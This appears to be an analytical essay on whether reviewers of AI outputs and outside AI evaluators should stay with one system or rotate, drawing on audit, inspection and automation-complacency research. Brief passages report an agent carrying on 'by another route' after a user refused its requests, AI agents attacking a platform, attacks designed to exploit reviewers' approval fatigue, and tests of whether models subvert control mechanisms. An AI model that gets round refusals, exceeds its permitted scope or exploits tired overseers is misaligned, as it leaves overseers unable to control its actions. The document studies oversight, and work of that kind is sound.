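Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, define trust as checking less often when checks are costly. In one strategy in their mathematical model, a user checks every round until a product has behaved safely several times in a row, and after that checks only occasionally. With a threshold of θ safe rounds, a probability q of checking in each later round, and a cost ε per check, the average cost over r rounds is:

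(θε + (r − θ)qε) ÷ r

A user who checks every output until three in a row are good, and then has a 10% chance of checking each one, would do about 13% as much checking over 100 rounds as a user who checked every time. In the model, developers choose between a safe product and an unsafe one, so a few checks are informative. An AI system that is right most of the time is harder to judge, because even a fairly unreliable system would be expected to produce three good outputs in a row.

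We can calculate how little they show. If a system's error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n randomly chosen outputs is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Outputs checked, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A radiologist who has checked 100 reports and found no errors can rule out an error rate above about 3%. If ten radiologists have each checked ten reports instead, each can rule out only a rate above about 26%. This seems to be a strong argument for stable pairing, since the hospital pays for 100 checks either way.

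But the hospital can get the 3% back by keeping a shared record. Ten radiologists who write down their results have 100 error-free checks between them, and any of them can read the total.

Pooling is even more useful for learning which cases to doubt, because that takes far more evidence than estimating an overall error rate. Suppose the 100 reports cover ten kinds of scan, with ten reports each. The radiologist who checked them all can rule out an overall error rate above 3%, but for each kind of scan can only rule out a rate above 26%. Lowering that limit to 3% for every kind would take 1,000 error-free checks. At 40 checks a day each, one radiologist would need 25 working days, while ten who shared a record would need two and a half.

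These bounds assume that reviewers choose reports at random, that the AI version stays the same, and that reviewers recognise every error they see. The last assumption matters most. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors, 100 apparently clean checks rule out only error rates above about 6%. If all ten radiologists overlook the same faint bleeds, pooling their checks will not reveal those errors. Pooling therefore does not reduce the need for confirmed outcomes.

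### The missing experiment

The third premise is possible but unproven. If a system's errors follow a pattern and people find out the results, they can learn which cases to doubt. But the studies of ordinary work do not show that long-serving reviewers learn this, or that they learn it better than colleagues who move between systems.

This is partly because researchers seldom study lasting pairings. De Jong points out that most evaluations of AI-assisted decisions take place in a single session. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 papers reporting 54 experiments on human-AI teams and found that 34 papers paired one person with one AI. In the largest group, of 18 studies, an AI gave advice and a person usually made the final decision, which is close to reviewing an output.

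Hughes and Habli classed 14 of those 18 teams as long-term, but the participants did not necessarily work together for long. Because many papers did not specify how long a team should last, Hughes and Habli considered whether people would do the task once or repeatedly in real life. Their classification also doesn't record whether a team's members stay the same. The review covers papers up to April 2025 that used "human-AI team" or a close variant in the title or keywords, so it would have missed any comparison described in other terms.

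A direct experiment would randomly assign reviewers either to stay with one AI system or to switch among several of similar reliability. Both groups would do the same amount of work, so that practice at the task could not explain any difference between them. The researchers would need to know which outputs were wrong, and would count correct outputs rejected as well as errors caught.

Such an experiment would be large but possible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 60%, each group would have to review about 385 errors, or 7,700 outputs at an error rate of 5%. Ten radiologists each checking 40 reports a day would review that many in about 19 working days. In practice the experiment would take longer, because results from the same reviewer tend to be correlated, and the stable group would need time to get to know its system before the count began.

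A third group of reviewers could switch systems but read a list of each system's known errors, to test whether good records can replace familiarity.

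## How familiarity makes reviewers less attentive

The fourth premise is that reviewers who stay with one system gain more from knowing it than they lose in attention and independence. Attention comes first because a reviewer who doesn't look at an output cannot apply their knowledge of the system to it.

### When checking less is a mistake

Not everyone who checks less is complacent, since complacency means checking less than the risk warrants. A check is worth making when:

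e × r × L > k

Here e is the probability that the output is wrong, r is the probability that a reviewer who checks it recognises the error, L is the harm from a missed error, and k is the cost of the check. Suppose a radiologist recognises 60% of the errors in the reports they check, and the harm from a missed error is 100 times the cost of a check. If 5% of reports are wrong, the expected benefit of a check is three times its cost (0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3). If the supplier improves the system until only 0.5% are wrong, the expected benefit falls to less than a third of the cost, and the radiologist is right to spend most of that time elsewhere.

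A radiologist who cuts back on checking in the same way while the error rate is still 5% is complacent. Since the radiologist sees few errors in either case, researchers studying complacency need to measure the errors that reviewers miss.

### Investigators who return to the same plant

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects plants that make medical devices, and manufacturers recall faulty devices. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) used these recalls to judge the inspections, studying 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants over seven years. According to Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, Ball preferred recalls to the number of violations that investigators record, because violations may fall when a plant improves.

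The researchers used a Cox proportional hazard model. A plant's hazard is its risk of a recall at a given moment, and the model treats it as a baseline that each characteristic of the plant or inspection multiplies:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The characteristics include the result of the inspection, the plant's recent recalls, the number of products it makes, and how often the same investigator has been there. A coefficient of 0.18, for example, multiplies the hazard by e^0.18, or about 1.2.

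Inspection results predicted later recalls well when the investigator was visiting a plant for the first time, but became unreliable on repeat visits. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* reports that with each further visit by the same investigator, the hazard of a recall after a clean result rose by about 17% relative to the hazard after the worst result, which calls for official action. If a clean result on the first visit meant a hazard 30% lower than after the worst result, a clean result would mean a hazard 18% lower on the second visit and only 4% lower on the third.

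The hazard also rose with repeat visits, regardless of the result. Compared with an investigator's first visit, the hazard was 21% higher after the second and 57% higher after the third.

INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, gives the researchers' estimate that rotating investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel. That would be $8,000 per recall prevented. The release describes rotation as a solution the researchers tested, but the paper's abstract only proposes it. The estimate also assumes that the repeat visits caused the extra recalls.

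The number of visits of each kind suggests a smaller benefit.

| Investigator's visit to the plant | Inspections | Share of all inspections | Recall hazard, relative to a first visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,197 | 67% | 1 |
| Second | 1,285 | 27% | 1.21 |
| Third or later | 285 | 6% | 1.57 (third visit) |

If each inspection counts equally and the 57% applies to all the later visits, the average hazard is 1.09 times that of a first visit. Reducing the hazard of every visit to the first-visit level would then prevent about 8% of recalls, or 34 of the roughly 409 a year in the data. The 20% could still be right if recalls are concentrated at plants where the same investigator keeps returning. But the 57% is less certain than one might expect from a total of 4,767 inspections, because only 171 of them were third visits.

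### What else could explain the recalls

The FDA did not assign investigators at random, so the rise in hazard could have occurred because weaker investigators made more repeat visits. Ball and colleagues largely rule this out in their appendix, where the rise was just as large after they adjusted for differences between individual investigators.

Another possible explanation is that riskier plants get more repeat visits from the same investigator. Neither a plant's previous inspection result nor its recent recalls predicted how often the same investigator came back. Plants whose devices need the FDA's strictest form of approval did get more repeat visits, but the model adjusts for this. It also adjusts for differences between companies, but not for every difference between plants within the same company. A plant with a persistent problem missing from the data could have both more recalls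 and more repeat visits.

Recalls might also rise because an investigator who knows a plant well finds faults that others miss and pushes the company to recall its devices.

The order of the visits is some evidence against both explanations. Of the 1,570 repeat visits, 1,147 were back-to-back, meaning the same investigator had also made the previous inspection. Each back-to-back visit went with a hazard about 22% higher. When an investigator returned after a colleague had inspected the plant in between, the hazard was about 40% lower. If the investigator's knowledge of the plant or the plant's general riskiness explained the extra recalls, we would expect both kinds of repeat visit to go with a higher hazard.

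This comparison also has a weakness. An investigator can return to a plant after a colleague has inspected it only if the plant has had at least three inspections and two investigators, and such plants may differ from the rest. The 40% drop is so large that some of it probably reflects these differences.

Follow-up visits cannot explain all of the rise in hazard. The FDA might also send an investigator straight back to a plant where they had found problems, but the rise was at least as large when the researchers looked only at routine surveillance inspections.

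Even if repeat visits cause extra recalls, it is unclear whose behaviour changes. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017) reports that Ball spoke of a risk of inspector complacency. Siemsen suggested in the INFORMS release that familiarity lets the plant relax its standards.

Investigators who had visited a plant more often were about as likely as others to call for official action. They may have been just as strict, or the plants may have gotten worse while the investigators noticed less. For example, an investigator who finds 60% of 10 faults reports six, as does one who finds 40% of 15.

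The difference matters for AI review because managers who know their inspector can learn what that person overlooks, while an AI system that stays the same between updates does not become careless because its reviewer does. If part of the 57% came from managers becoming less careful, the figure would overstate the risk for a radiologist checking such a system. It would apply better to systems that adapt to their reviewers.

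### Auditors who return to the same factory

Brands that buy from overseas factories often pay auditing firms to check working conditions there. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 of these audits, which one large firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors answered a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an emergency exit was locked.

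Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5. The researchers compared each factory with itself over time, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain the result. They also adjusted for how many times the factory had already been audited, which matters because factories fix problems that auditors find. A factory's third audit found about 2.2 fewer violations than its first, a much bigger drop than the 0.3 associated with a returning auditor.

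If the adjustment works, the 4% reflects a fall in the share of violations that auditors report more than an improvement in the factory. An auditor who would have reported 60% of a factory's violations on a first visit would report about 58% on a return visit. This is the net effect, so returning auditors' knowledge of the factory did not make up for what they missed or chose not to report.

Assignment was again not random, but the firm told Short and colleagues that it depended on language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor, which have no obvious connection with how many violations a factory was hiding. The statistical evidence is not overwhelming (p = 0.03), and the researchers could not identify the cause of the result. They suggest that returning auditors may concentrate on the problems they found last time, or may come to see things as the managers do, which would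 be closer to a loss of independence than to inattention.

In both studies, the loss came from repeated visits to one site rather than from long service. Teams with longer-serving auditors reported more violations, though each extra year added less. Each additional training course that a team's best-trained member had taken was associated with 0.14 more violations, so two courses would roughly offset the effect of a returning auditor. In the device inspections, an investigator's experience at other plants had almost no association with recalls.

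Several audit firm managers told Short and colleagues that sending the same auditor back could make an audit quicker and cheaper. They may well be right, since familiar teams in hospitals and ambulances were also faster. But an auditor who finishes sooner because they already know the building also spends less time looking around it.

### Complacency towards machines

People become complacent about automation too, even though most automation can't make them feel welcome, as a factory manager can with an auditor. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on the subject in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. They neglect the automated task because it seems to be going well without them.

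Complacency is partly a matter of workload. A developer, new or experienced, who approves a coding agent's commands while writing other code has a strong reason to look away from the agent. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among both experts and beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate it.

Automation bias is related to complacency but affects a different step, lowering the share of errors that a reviewer recognises after looking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. A complacent radiologist does not open the scan, whereas one with automation bias may open it, see a faint shadow, and dismiss it because the system's draft does not mention it.

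The report finds that the bias persists with new AI tools, and that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. It adds that people may follow wrong advice because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. A reviewer can believe this before becoming familiar with the system, after reading the supplier's accuracy figures.

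### Why people miss rare errors

Even an attentive reviewer tends to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and know it mainly from visual search, where people look for a target in a series of images. Signal detection theory suggests one reason. For a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a missed error and a needless rejection equally, the best criterion is:

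c = ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ d′

The share of outputs that are wrong is p, and d′ is the reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. As errors become rarer, the reviewer should demand more evidence before rejecting an output. The table shows the result for a reviewer whose d′ stays at 2.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Catch rate | Share of right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
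| 5% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

This reviewer misses most of the rare errors because an output that looks slightly odd is usually fine, not because they have become tired or careless. If a missed error is 19 times as bad as a needless rejection, the best catch rate when 5% of outputs are wrong goes back up to 84%, but the reviewer then also rejects 16% of correct outputs. An organisation that wants a high catch rate for rare errors has to tell reviewers that it accepts these needless rejections.

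The same calculation also supports stable pairing. If experience with the system raised the reviewer's d′ from 2 to 2.5, the catch rate when 5% of outputs are wrong would rise from 32% to 53%, and the reviewer would reject hardly any more correct outputs. Knowledge of the error boundary is therefore especially valuable when errors are rare, provided that the reviewer keeps checking the outputs.

### Approving an AI agent's requests out of habit

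When a coding agent asks permission for each action, nearly every request is harmless. Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone does not show complacency, because about 97% of the requests may deserve approval.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative because the researchers knew which request was bad. Partway through a coding session, they changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

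Complacency could explain the decline, but Anthropic did not report that it varied the timing at random. Testers who click quickly get through more requests, so those who reached 50 requests may have been the least careful from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

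People did better in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Thirty-four participants who reviewed an agent's actions one at a time each saw seven that went beyond what the agent should have done. They approved 96 of the 238, or 40.3%, whereas Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of their dangerous commands. Seeing seven bad requests instead of one may have kept participants more alert, as the prevalence effect would predict, but the tasks and the people also differed. The approval rates come from an exploratory analysis.

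Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping review when short of time. One said that after they refused several requests, the agent carried on by another route, and they couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set. A reviewer who has had that experience may read later requests and still approve them because refusing seems pointless.

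Some requests contain little for a reviewer to notice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains, so an alert newcomer would probably approve it too. The reports cover only failures, so they do not show how often review prevented one.

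Attackers may also try to make habitual approval worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Whether a new reviewer would be more alert

Reassignment can restore attention only if a reviewer's complacency is specific to the current pairing. The inspection studies suggest that it sometimes is. Investigators with years of experience at other plants still produced informative results on their first visit to a new one, so whatever changed on later visits did not carry over between plants.

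With AI systems, more of the reviewer's inattention probably comes from the work itself or would persist with a different agent. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, before a long run of harmless requests could have dulled their attention. If the fall in the detection rate from 17% to 5% is real and changing reviewers reverses it completely, the rate only returns to 17%. It may stay lower if the replacement has spent the morning approving another agent's commands, because the requests look much the same. Giving the original reviewer a short break might work as well as replacing them. An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving some reviewers a different agent after 50 requests, giving others a break, and letting the rest continue.

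Changing the requests may help more than changing the reviewer. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some plan rejections are surely matters of taste, but the difference suggests that the same people do read requests that are infrequent and give them something to judge.

Where reviewers examine whole outputs, the balance depends on how much the experienced reviewer knows. A newcomer catches more errors only if:

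newcomer's share of outputs checked ÷ experienced reviewer's share > experienced reviewer's recognition rate ÷ newcomer's

This assumes that both radiologists report every error they recognise. With the recognition rates invented earlier, 70% for an experienced radiologist and 50% for a newcomer, the newcomer has to check 1.4 times as many reports properly to catch as many errors. If the experienced radiologist still checks 80% of reports properly, the newcomer can't match that, because it would mean checking 112%. If the experienced radiologist has slipped to 40%, the newcomer can easily do better, because checking 56% is enough to match.

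## How long assignments affect a reviewer's independence

A reviewer can recognise that an output is wrong and still not report it. Suppose a hospital bought an AI system because its senior radiologist recommended it, and the same radiologist now checks the system's reports. The radiologist may spot every error but record some as differences of style, because a long list of errors would make the purchase look like a mistake.

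Managers can't easily tell this from complacency, because an error appears in the records as an approval whether the reviewer missed it or kept quiet about it. But the two problems need different remedies. A break might restore the radiologist's attention, but it would not change their stake in the purchase.

### Who the reviewer is tied to

Reviewers usually hesitate to criticize a system because of people, such as the developers who built it or the manager who bought it. An evaluator who moves from one Claude model to the next still works with the same Anthropic staff and depends on Anthropic for access. The move does remove one reason to hesitate, because the evaluator has no earlier verdict on the new model to defend.

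The table compares this move with two other changes an organisation could make. Its entries are judgements about what each change would do by itself.

| Why the reviewer hesitates | Same reviewer, another model from the same company | New reviewer from the same outside firm | Someone other than the company chooses and pays the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved the system before | Helps | Helps | No effect |
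| Is friends with the developers | Little effect | Helps | No effect |
| Works for a firm that wants more business from the company | No effect | No effect | Helps |
| Hopes for a job at the company | No effect | Little effect | No effect |

Replacing the reviewer is less effective if the new reviewer is reluctant to contradict a colleague who gave approval in their firm's name. Under all three changes, a reviewer's hope of a job at the company they review is still a problem, so some regulators impose a cooling-off period during which former reviewers may not work for that company.

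### Changing the partner who leads an audit

Financial auditors have dealt with this problem the longest. A company pays an accounting firm to check its accounts, and one of the firm's partners leads the work. In the United States, the lead partner on a listed company's audit must step down after five years in a row and stay away from that client for another five. The firm itself can keep the client indefinitely.

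The usual argument for the limit is that a new partner takes a fresh look. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, tested this in China, which also has a five-year limit. They had data on audit adjustments, the corrections auditors require to a company's draft accounts before publication. Adjustments were more frequent in the new partner's first year, as the argument predicts, but also in the departing partner's last year.

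A fresh look can't explain the increase in the last year, because the departing partner had been there for years. A likelier explanation is that partners become stricter when they know a successor will soon go through their work. If so, part of the benefit comes from expecting a second reviewer, and an organisation could get it without moving anyone by having someone else re-check a sample of the work.

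More adjustments do not necessarily mean that auditors caught a larger share of the errors. The companies' drafts may have contained more mistakes in those years, or a partner may have demanded some unnecessary corrections. Still, adjustments are closer to a count of caught errors than the data most researchers in this field can get.

The American evidence is less favourable to rotation. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used data from the US audit regulator on many listed companies. They found no evidence that audit quality declined on average the longer a partner stayed with a client, and little support for the idea that a new partner's fresh look improved it.

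Gipper and colleagues found that audit hours fell and fees rose over a partner's time with a client, so a change of partner tends to mean more hours of work for a lower fee. The accounting firm therefore seems to bear much of the cost of a change. The researchers think that firms also work to prevent disruption around a required change, which they can do because they know years in advance when it will happen.

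The American result does not show that the limit is useless. Nearly every partner in the data had to leave after five years, so the researchers could compare a partner's fourth year with the first, but not with a fifteenth. The limit may prevent a decline that would only appear later. The limit also does not change the accounting firm's own interest in keeping the client, so neither study tests what would happen without that interest.

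### Who chooses and pays the auditor in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who chose and paid the auditor. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Before the experiment, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, had independent teams repeat the auditors' measurements. Under the usual system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when about 59% did. The auditors therefore reported at most about 12% of the plants in violation (7 ÷ 59).

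The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Carelessness would not produce this pattern, because a careless auditor would get some readings too high and others too low. Some auditors may not have measured at all, since an auditor who already knows which result the client wants has little reason to climb the chimney to take a measurement. A loss of independence can therefore also lead a reviewer to check less.

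The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One kept the usual system. For the other, they made several changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They had independent teams re-measure a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard. The plants responded by polluting less, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

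This is strong evidence that the conditions of an auditor's appointment affect what the auditor reports. It is not evidence for rotation, because Duflo and colleagues did not compare auditors who stayed at a plant for a long time with those who stayed briefly. It also does not show how much each of the four changes contributed. Testing every combination would take 16 groups, with only about 30 plants in each.

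The comparison with AI is closest when a developer chooses and pays its own outside reviewer. The problem is smaller when a hospital employs its own radiologists to check a supplier's system, provided the supplier has no say in choosing them.

### Bank examiners and resident nuclear inspectors

Some government inspectors work for years inside the organisations they inspect, and agencies limit these stays. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, has a policy of moving the examiner in charge of a large bank after five years. US law also bars senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave the government, from taking paid work at a bank they examined.

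The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear safety regulator, places resident inspectors at power plants, where they have offices and watch the daily work. The NRC usually limits an inspector to seven years at one plant.

These limits suggest that both agencies think a complicated site takes a long time to learn. The agencies set them by judgement, not experiment, so the limits do not show that five or seven years is the right number. A new examiner may also report more or fewer problems for reasons unrelated to independence, because bank supervisors differ in how strict they are.

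The industries pay for much of this inspection through compulsory fees, but a bank can't choose its examiner or stop paying because it dislikes a finding. The arrangement resembles the central pool in Gujarat in this respect. The term limit adds to protections that the inspectors have from their first day.

### METR's team at Anthropic

AI companies have begun to bring outside evaluators into their offices without most of those protections. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and the company's own.

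According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction but may not reveal what Anthropic removed.

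METR is at the top of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. That may be a sensible way to build a working relationship, but it also makes an evaluator's prospects depend on a decision by the company it is evaluating.

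UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' physical presence and access to internal systems, but not their appointment, because Anthropic chose METR and negotiated the terms with it. NDTV notes that experts have raised this concern about both Anthropic and OpenAI.

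Money is less of a problem here than in Gujarat. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it depends on companies for access to the material it reviews (METR, 2026). METR discloses that developers have also given it tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and charge for the use of their models. In August 2026 it reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could probably operate without any one company's tokens. Access is harder to replace, because only Anthropic can give a reviewer access to Anthropic's material.

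METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports provide some evidence on whether repeated work has made METR reluctant to criticise. It published reviews in October 2025 and in March, May, October and November 2026. In the May review, METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated AI research. METR's objections included the small sample and the wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on.

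A reviewer in its third round with the same company was therefore willing to publish a serious criticism. We can't tell from this whether METR publishes every serious criticism it has, since a reviewer that held back half of them would still publish the other half. The May review also came before METR's staff had desks at Anthropic, so it is weak evidence about how daily contact will affect METR's independence.

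### Shorter stays at OpenAI

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which had tested Claude Code's automated check for Anthropic, is sending six people for four months. Their task, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is to find out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control.

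Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on site reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training. OpenAI calls its own researchers the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

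METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI are the same size, but their terms differ.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 6 |
| Length of stay | No end date in Reuters' account | 4 months |
| Access | Close to that of the company's risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI selects the staff, and Apollo can suggest names |
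| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information it withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No veto, narrow redactions | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the published evidence |

The terms for Apollo come mainly from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which adds that OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because it was unfavourable.

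Another condition is that Apollo can't publish what employees tell its evaluators unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the announcement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's logs. If it found no logs and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

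A rule of this kind protects the company from rumours, but it also means that a reviewer's own independence is not enough. For an outside evaluator, the last step in catching an error has two parts:

P(acts) = P(evaluator is willing to report) × P(the terms allow it)

Rotation can affect only the first part. If the terms block 30% of what evaluators would report, even a team with no ties to anyone at OpenAI could still report at most 70% of its findings.

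### Critics and OpenAI's reply

Most criticism of OpenAI's programme has been about these terms, not about how well the evaluators know the company. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

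She argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If someone OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may deter employees who want to raise a concern quietly. thezvi sees a further deterrent in OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information during an outside collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised.

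Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what is under investigation. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its account of the terms matches the other critics'.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, Boise State Public Radio reports. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, called the access "deep" and said it covers the tools and models that matter most for judging safety claims.

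Both sides can be right, because the terms can give deep access to a few models and almost none to the rest of the company. They may be adequate for deciding whether a particular training run rewarded deception, but they are poorly suited to finding out whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments addresses that question.

### What a longer stay would add

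The argument for longer assignments is that reviewers need time to understand an AI company. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones reports that they first had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they judged these agents significantly less reliable than human researchers.

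Six days is an extreme case, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited time, access and information, which can make their evaluations less rigorous.

A team on a short stay spends much of its time getting oriented. Suppose it needs three weeks to learn where a company keeps its records and whom to ask about them. A six-week stay then leaves half the time for the assessment, a stay of four months, or about 17 weeks, leaves 82%, and a one-year stay leaves 94%. Extending the stay to five years would raise the share only to 99%. The three weeks are a guess, and a team would surely go on learning after that, but most of the gain from a longer stay seems likely to come in the first year.

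Narrow jobs may need even less time. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities (METR). These evaluators could test their attacks directly without first having to understand the whole company.

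A longer stay also can't make up for a small team. In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. Krell's company sells security services, but his point about workload is sound. If the AI company produces documents faster than six people can read them, their backlog will be larger after a second year.

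### Term limits and the next contract

The daily contact that makes long assignments useful is also a reason to limit them. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. That should help METR learn about problems that nobody wrote down. But after two years of such contact, METR's staff may be more reluctant to publish a finding that embarrasses someone they like, or more inclined to accept Anthropic's reasons for a decision.

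But a short stay can also weaken independence if the company decides whether there will be another. An evaluator has a reason to hold back a finding when:

d × V > B

Here d is how much the finding would raise the chance that the company ends the relationship, V is the value of the next engagement to the evaluator, and B is what the evaluator gains by publishing, such as a reputation for honesty. V can be large even if the evaluator takes no payment, because an organisation that exists to study these systems values access to them.

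With six-week contracts, a company could make this decision eight times a year. With a two-year contract it couldn't cancel, it would make the decision once, and the evaluator could publish for most of that time without worrying about the decision. A single fixed term with no renewal would remove V for the individual evaluators, though their employer might still want to send a new team. If someone other than the company chose the evaluators, as in Gujarat, a critical finding would no longer affect the choice, and d would be close to zero.

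This pressure could matter for OpenAI's first agreements because they are pilots. OpenAI and Transluce already intend to do a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access, according to the terms thezvi quotes. Transluce therefore has something to lose if the first assessment goes badly for OpenAI. Nothing suggests it will hold back, and it too has a reputation to protect. But the four-month and six-week limits on these stays do not protect independence the way a limit on audit partners does, because the same company can invite the same people back.

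The prospect of a future job or takeover creates similar pressures. thezvi cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might later buy it or hire its staff. The protocols that OpenAI published include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Cool-off periods, like the one-year rule for bank examiners, address a reviewer's hopes of a job at the company, but moving the reviewer to another model does not.

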